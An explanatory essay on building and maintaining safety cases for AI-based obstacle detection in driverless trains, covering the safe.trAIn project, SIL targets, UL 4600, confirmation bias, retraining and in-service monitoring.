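Zeller and Schnitzer work at Siemens and took part in safe.trAIn, a publicly funded German project that built an example safety case for a driverless regional train. Zeller (2025) names two safety objectives in the conference talk *safe.trAIn*. The train must detect people on the track, and it must detect heavy obstacles, such as trees or cars, that could injure its passengers in a collision.

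The project wants the train to be as good overall as a human driver, and sets the target at a 1% probability of failure on demand. It equates this with a measure from machine learning called recall, the share of real obstacles that the system detects:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall = missed obstacles ÷ all obstacles

If the system detects 990 of 1,000 obstacles, its recall is 99% and it just meets the target. On the demand scale, this is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

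The target is adequate only if obstacles are rare, as Zeller says they are for regional trains. If the train met one every 100 hours, with a 1% miss rate it would miss one every 10,000 hours, which is too often even for SIL 1 on the hourly scale.

A comparison with human drivers can justify quite different safety targets, depending on which evidence the maker uses. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report an earlier risk analysis that assigned automated driving functions levels from SIL 1 up to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. They add that simply assuming one human error per 1,000 hours leads to comparatively strict targets, whereas the low share of collisions that drivers can prevent points to more lenient ones.

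### Several detectors and five lines of argument

The safe.trAIn system combines results from several components, rather than relying on one network, to determine whether an object is an obstacle for the train. Three object detectors, one of which uses no AI, process camera and lidar data. Another network finds the track in the camera image, and satellite positioning and a map help locate the train. Monitors check the components and the whole system during operation.

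Zeller bases the safety case on five lines of argument: orderly processes, redundancy in the architecture, enough human understanding of why the system gives its answers, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. The project expects a strong line of argument to make up for a weak one.

In the work on understanding, the team used a method that measures how strongly a human concept influences a network's answer. For the answer "obstacle", the concepts "vehicle" and "person on the rails" received identical scores. Zeller interprets this to mean that the network was responding to something the two kinds of picture have in common. If that is the surroundings, for instance, the network may fail to detect a person in different surroundings, and an overall recall figure wouldn't reveal this.

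For monitoring, the researchers developed PROWL, a program that looks for objects outside the described operating domain. In Zeller's examples, it finds a shopping cart and a signal box. It can also mark parts of a known object as unfamiliar when the object's usual features aren't visible, as one example with a person's pose shows. This could help with the crouching worker, although Zeller says it is hard to separate unfamiliar objects from the background.

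### Twenty-two AI safety concerns

The argument centers on a list of 22 *AI safety concerns*, which are problems specific to AI that could make the system less safe. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use the list. Engineers choose the concerns that apply, divide each into concrete goals, and write a yes-or-no requirement for each goal. They then measure and improve the system until it meets every requirement.

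Zeller and Schnitzer give the following evidence for the train:

| Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Poorly specified operating domain | A set process for describing it, with several kinds of evidence that it is complete and consistent |
| Poorly planned performance requirements, thin documentation, untrustworthy data sources, poor understanding of the data, poor design choices | Reviews and documents |
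| Too little transparency for those affected | Records of the whole life cycle and a manual that explains how the network decides |
| Biased data, wrong labels, unrepresentative data, bad division into training and test data | Measurements of data quality, some of which experts must interpret |
| Overfitting or underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analyses, explanation methods, robustness tests |
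| Hardware problems, integration problems | Tests on the target hardware and established practice for safety software |
| Problems with operational data | Runs on test tracks, or in normal service without control of the train |
| Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift | Not demonstrated |
| Concept drift | Considered irrelevant |

Four important concerns remain open. The project team could not show that simulated images are close enough to real ones. The team still needs a way to find corner cases, which are rare and difficult situations within the operating domain, and a reliable detector for situations missing from the training data. It didn't address uncertainty as a concern in the safety case, though Zeller says the architecture partly calculates it. The literature describes methods for detecting data drift, a gradual change in what the cameras record, but the team hasn't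 applied them to the train.

These gaps also affect concerns that the table lists as covered. Schnitzer and colleagues test robustness partly by altering real pictures to imitate poor light or bad weather, so the result depends on how realistic the imitation is. Corner cases have the same problem because railways have few real pictures of accidents.

The project excludes concept drift, a change in the right answer for the same input, because people won't evolve during the lifetime of a train. This seems too narrow, because requirements can change too. If the railway later decides that trains must also stop for sheep, the right answer for a sheep on the track will change.

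Schnitzer and colleagues also leave out deliberate attacks on the network, because these were judged very unlikely in the risk analysis. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska disagree in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, giving the example of someone shining a light on a switched-off signal. A safety case should at least record doubt about this exclusion, since the likelihood of an attack can change much faster than the likelihood of snow.

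### From a metric to a SIL

The yes-or-no requirements contain thresholds, and it is hard to derive these from a SIL. For the track-finding network, Schnitzer and colleagues use a measure called intersection over union:

intersection over union = pixels marked by both network and label ÷ pixels marked by either

If the network and the label each mark 1,000 pixels as track and agree on 900 of them, the intersection over union is 900/1,100, or about 82%. This value is the same whether the 100 missing pixels are a thin strip along the rails, which hardly matters, or the whole far end of the track, in which case the train might ignore a person standing there.

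The thresholds for wrong labels have a similar problem. Schnitzer and colleagues propose training one copy of the network with accurate labels and another with deliberately damaged ones, then limiting how much their performance may differ. The experiment is sensible, but a SIL does not determine whether the limit should be one percentage point or five. Schnitzer and colleagues leave such decisions to a team of safety, AI and railway experts and warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence. They also acknowledge that dealing with all the concerns does not provide an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm.

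Zeller asks of such results: "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" Existing standards have no accepted recipe for getting from them to a SIL.

Recall is easier to connect to the target because both concern missed obstacles. Detecting 300 representative obstacles without a miss would support the 1% figure, provided that detections too late for braking count as misses. The work on labels, bias and corner cases can then help justify the assumption that the measured recall will hold in service. I think this is the most useful role for the 22 concerns, but tests are still needed to measure the recall itself.

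Thomas and Conrad suggest reducing the gap by dividing the operating domain into many very small domains, such as a person standing on straight track in light rain at dusk. Engineers would state the required behaviour for each and check that the training data and tests cover it. They think a trained component might then reach a level similar to "basic integrity", the railway category below SIL 1, or perhaps SIL 1 itself, depending on the methods and rigour. For higher levels, they rely on the architecture around the component.

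According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, the TÜV inspection organisations in the project prepared a conceptual assessment. This is useful feedback on the approach, but it does not authorise train operation.

### Applying UL 4600 to trains

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and written mainly with cars in mind. It requires a safety case and lists what it must cover. Haxthausen and colleagues used a thought experiment to examine whether an autonomous train could meet the standard's section on autonomy. They concluded that this is feasible for freight trains, metros and trams, but not for high-speed trains.

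They set the limit at 120 kilometres per hour because they found no evidence of reliable obstacle detection at higher speeds. Decelerating at 1 metre per second squared, a train needs about 560 metres to stop from 120 kilometres per hour and about 2.4 kilometres from 250 kilometres per hour.

Their train keeps as much as possible under existing railway standards. Conventional software makes all the decisions about movement and braking, so only the perception functions need UL 4600. Each perception function has two channels, one with conventional image processing or simple sensors and one with AI. If both report an obstacle at different distances, the train uses the shorter distance. If they contradict each other for longer than a permitted time, the train makes an emergency stop. The length of that time matters because a train at 108 km/h travels 30 metres every second.

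Haxthausen and colleagues believe that a train relying only on trained perception cannot currently be certified. They argue that pairing trained perception with a conventional channel reduces the amount of test and training data required. Provided neither channel has systematic errors, they treat the channels' failures as independent and multiply their probabilities.

A frozen network is unlikely to meet that condition, because its errors are systematic. Haxthausen and colleagues also don't calculate the remaining risk, which full conformity would require. The study therefore gives a convincing plan for organising the safety case but doesn't show that a real detector would pass.

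Their proposed test set would contain every kind of object equally often, so that good results for other adults can't hide a weakness with wheelchair users. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a failure rate calculated from the results must be corrected for how often each kind of object occurs in real use, as in rare-event sampling.

### The criticism of confirmation bias

A team that must show a train is safe may look harder for evidence of safety than for evidence against it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) attributes this criticism of safety cases to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson.

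Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some objections that they say rest on false premises, such as the idea that people write safety cases only at the end of development. However, they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that keeping a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

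In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes* (2014), Ladkin asked why assessors in civil aviation don't suffer badly from the same bias if it is such a big problem. A contributor to another discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. This is a fair reply to the claim that safety cases are worse than other methods, but it doesn't show that either group is free of bias.

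The most practical answer is to assign someone to argue against the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a systematic search for defeaters throughout development, including a *countercase*, a complete argument that the top claim is false. For the train, one team might try to prove that the detector misses people a driver would have seen. Such a team would be a useful addition to safe.trAIn's method, in which every goal is to show that a concern is absent.

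### What breaks a valid case

A safety case can be correct on the first day and wrong a year later. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists missing or ignored procedures for managing change among the signs of a poor safety culture. For the train, a procedure has to connect each type of change with the assumptions it affects:

- Retraining changes the weights, so tests and proofs of the old network no longer describe the one on the train.
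- A new camera may have a different lens, resolution or delay. The network can stay the same while its training images stop representing what it receives.
- The surroundings may change. Haxthausen and colleagues mention new noise barriers and restrictions on weedkillers, both of which alter the appearance of the trackside. A new housing estate may also bring more people onto the line, which makes a 1% miss rate more dangerous.
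- An unexpected failure in service may occur without any change to the train. It shows that a claim was false or that somebody overlooked a hazard.

Freezing a network keeps its safety evidence valid for longest, but leaves known errors uncorrected while operating conditions change. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet safer in the long run, even when some repairs are imperfect. Freezing a network for the life of a train is therefore unlikely to be the safest policy.

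Haxthausen and colleagues recommend planned updates, where the network stays frozen between releases and each new release needs a new evaluation. They advise against learning in service, because the maker would have to demonstrate in advance that nothing the network learns can ever make the train unsafe. Learning in service would also weaken the operating record, because if each of 100 trains learns from its own journeys, there are soon 100 different networks whose failure-free hours cannot simply be added together.

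### Illustration: retraining the detector

Suppose the detector misses the track worker crouching beside a grey cabinet. The engineers collect 2,000 pictures of people crouching beside equipment, add them to the training data and retrain the network. They don't change its structure, the cameras or the operating domain.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and required SIL | Still valid, unless the miss reveals an overlooked hazard |
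| Hardware failure rates and brake tests | Still valid |
| Checks of the program that runs the network | Still valid, but engineers must confirm that the right weights are installed |
| Checks of the old images and labels | Still valid, but the new images and the balance of the whole collection need checking |
| Recall, robustness and explanation tests | Need repeating on images that played no part in training |
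| Formal proofs about the network | Need rerunning |
| Formal proofs about the braking program | Still valid if their assumptions about the detector hold |
| Failure-free hours | Apply to the old network |

An automated process like safe.trAIn's can repeat many of the tests and file the results in the safety case, but experts still have to interpret some of the results. Engineers also need new pictures of other people in other postures to test whether the repair works for them.

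When a network is retrained, any proof whose formula contains its weights has to be redone, including the robustness proof for every test image. In the study of antibiotic doses, the verifier would have to check the retrained network, but the proof about the patient's body would remain valid because it uses only the property that the verifier established. Similarly, the theorem that a train stops in time when it knows the distance to an obstacle doesn't depend on the detector's weights. If the verifier runs out of time on the new network, the maker loses a piece of evidence, even if the network has improved.

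The operating record is harder to recover. Suppose the old network had completed 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, enough to support a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. The new network has no operating hours, but engineers can replay recordings from the old network's hours and examine every situation in which the two networks disagree. At ten images a second, though, 3 million hours produce more than 100 billion images, and the railway has probably not kept them all. If it kept a random tenth, a replay without a dangerous failure would cover 300,000 hours and support a limit of one per 100,000 hours, which is ten times weaker. Engineers also need the right answers for these recordings, and they can't count any recordings from which they took the new training images.

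Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to put a system into service before it has a complete record, which they call *bootstrapping*. If other evidence gives an assessor 95% confidence that the system has no faults, a period without failure supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. Ten trains could run for six weeks to collect 10,000 hours, which would support a prediction for the next 100,000. Each further period without failure then supports a prediction for a longer one.

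They report the objection that early users face a higher risk, and reply that the estimated risk must be tolerable from the start. For the detector, the prior confidence is again the larger difficulty. The method also assumes that the future resembles the past, so evidence from earlier periods may no longer apply after each retraining.

A separate safety controller can avoid much of this work. If the safety case relies only on the controller, the controller's formal proof, SIL and operating record all remain valid after the network is retrained. The engineers mainly have to check that the new network doesn't cause too many false stops. If the safety case also relies on the network, they have more to check. For example, the safety case may assume that the controller misses at most 1% of the network's errors. The new network will make different errors, so the engineers have to establish that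 share again.

### Monitoring in service

Between updates, the railway needs to notice when an assumption stops being true. UL 4600 has extensive requirements for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds used to check whether a claim in the safety case is still valid. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a self-driving car should stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. Coming closer doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, but if it happens too often, the claim that the car won't hit pedestrians becomes doubtful.

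The railway could check the network's detection rate in service using objects whose positions it already knows. Suppose a train passes 1,000 trackside marker boards a day, and the safety case assumes that the network detects at least 99% of them in time. The train should then average no more than about ten misses a day. If misses were independent, 25 or more in a day would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 days. Too many misses on only one train may be due to a dirty lens, while too many across the whole fleet may mean that plants have grown over the boards or that the latest retraining made the network worse.

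The railway can also check other assumptions in the safety case. It can record deceleration in ordinary stops to check the braking distance, and count people near the line to check how often the detector is needed. KAN describes building such checks into the system's software, so that the software can compare the assumptions with conditions during operation.

But marker boards are a poor substitute for people, and a count of detected people doesn't include those the network missed. The railway therefore also needs reports from track workers, recordings of near misses, and staff who review a random sample of images. Aviation has a strong tradition of such monitoring. Airlines report incidents, investigators focus on causes rather than blame, and the American regulator can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

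### Approving changes in advance

If every retraining needs a completely new approval, a maker may leave a known error in service for months. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve some changes to a medical device in advance, by authorising a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

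The agency's final guidance for AI software, first issued in December 2024, asks the maker to describe the planned modifications, set out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The device has to keep its intended use. If the maker departs from this plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally needs a new application.

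Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the original assessment. This rule alone doesn't allow a train maker to update a safety function, because railway approval has its own rules.

A plan for the obstacle detector might allow retraining on new images from the existing operating domain, with the same cameras and network structure. It could require that recall not fall for any group of people or type of weather, that a few trains use the new version first, and that the railway be able to return to the old one. Raising the speed limit from 120 to 160 kilometres per hour would need a separate approval, because the braking distance would be longer and the detector would have to recognise a person from farther away.

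The plan should also limit how many versions the maker may try. A network just below the required standard will pass a test at 95% confidence about one time in 20. If the maker tests 14 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. The maker would then need a stricter test, or test images that no earlier attempt had used.
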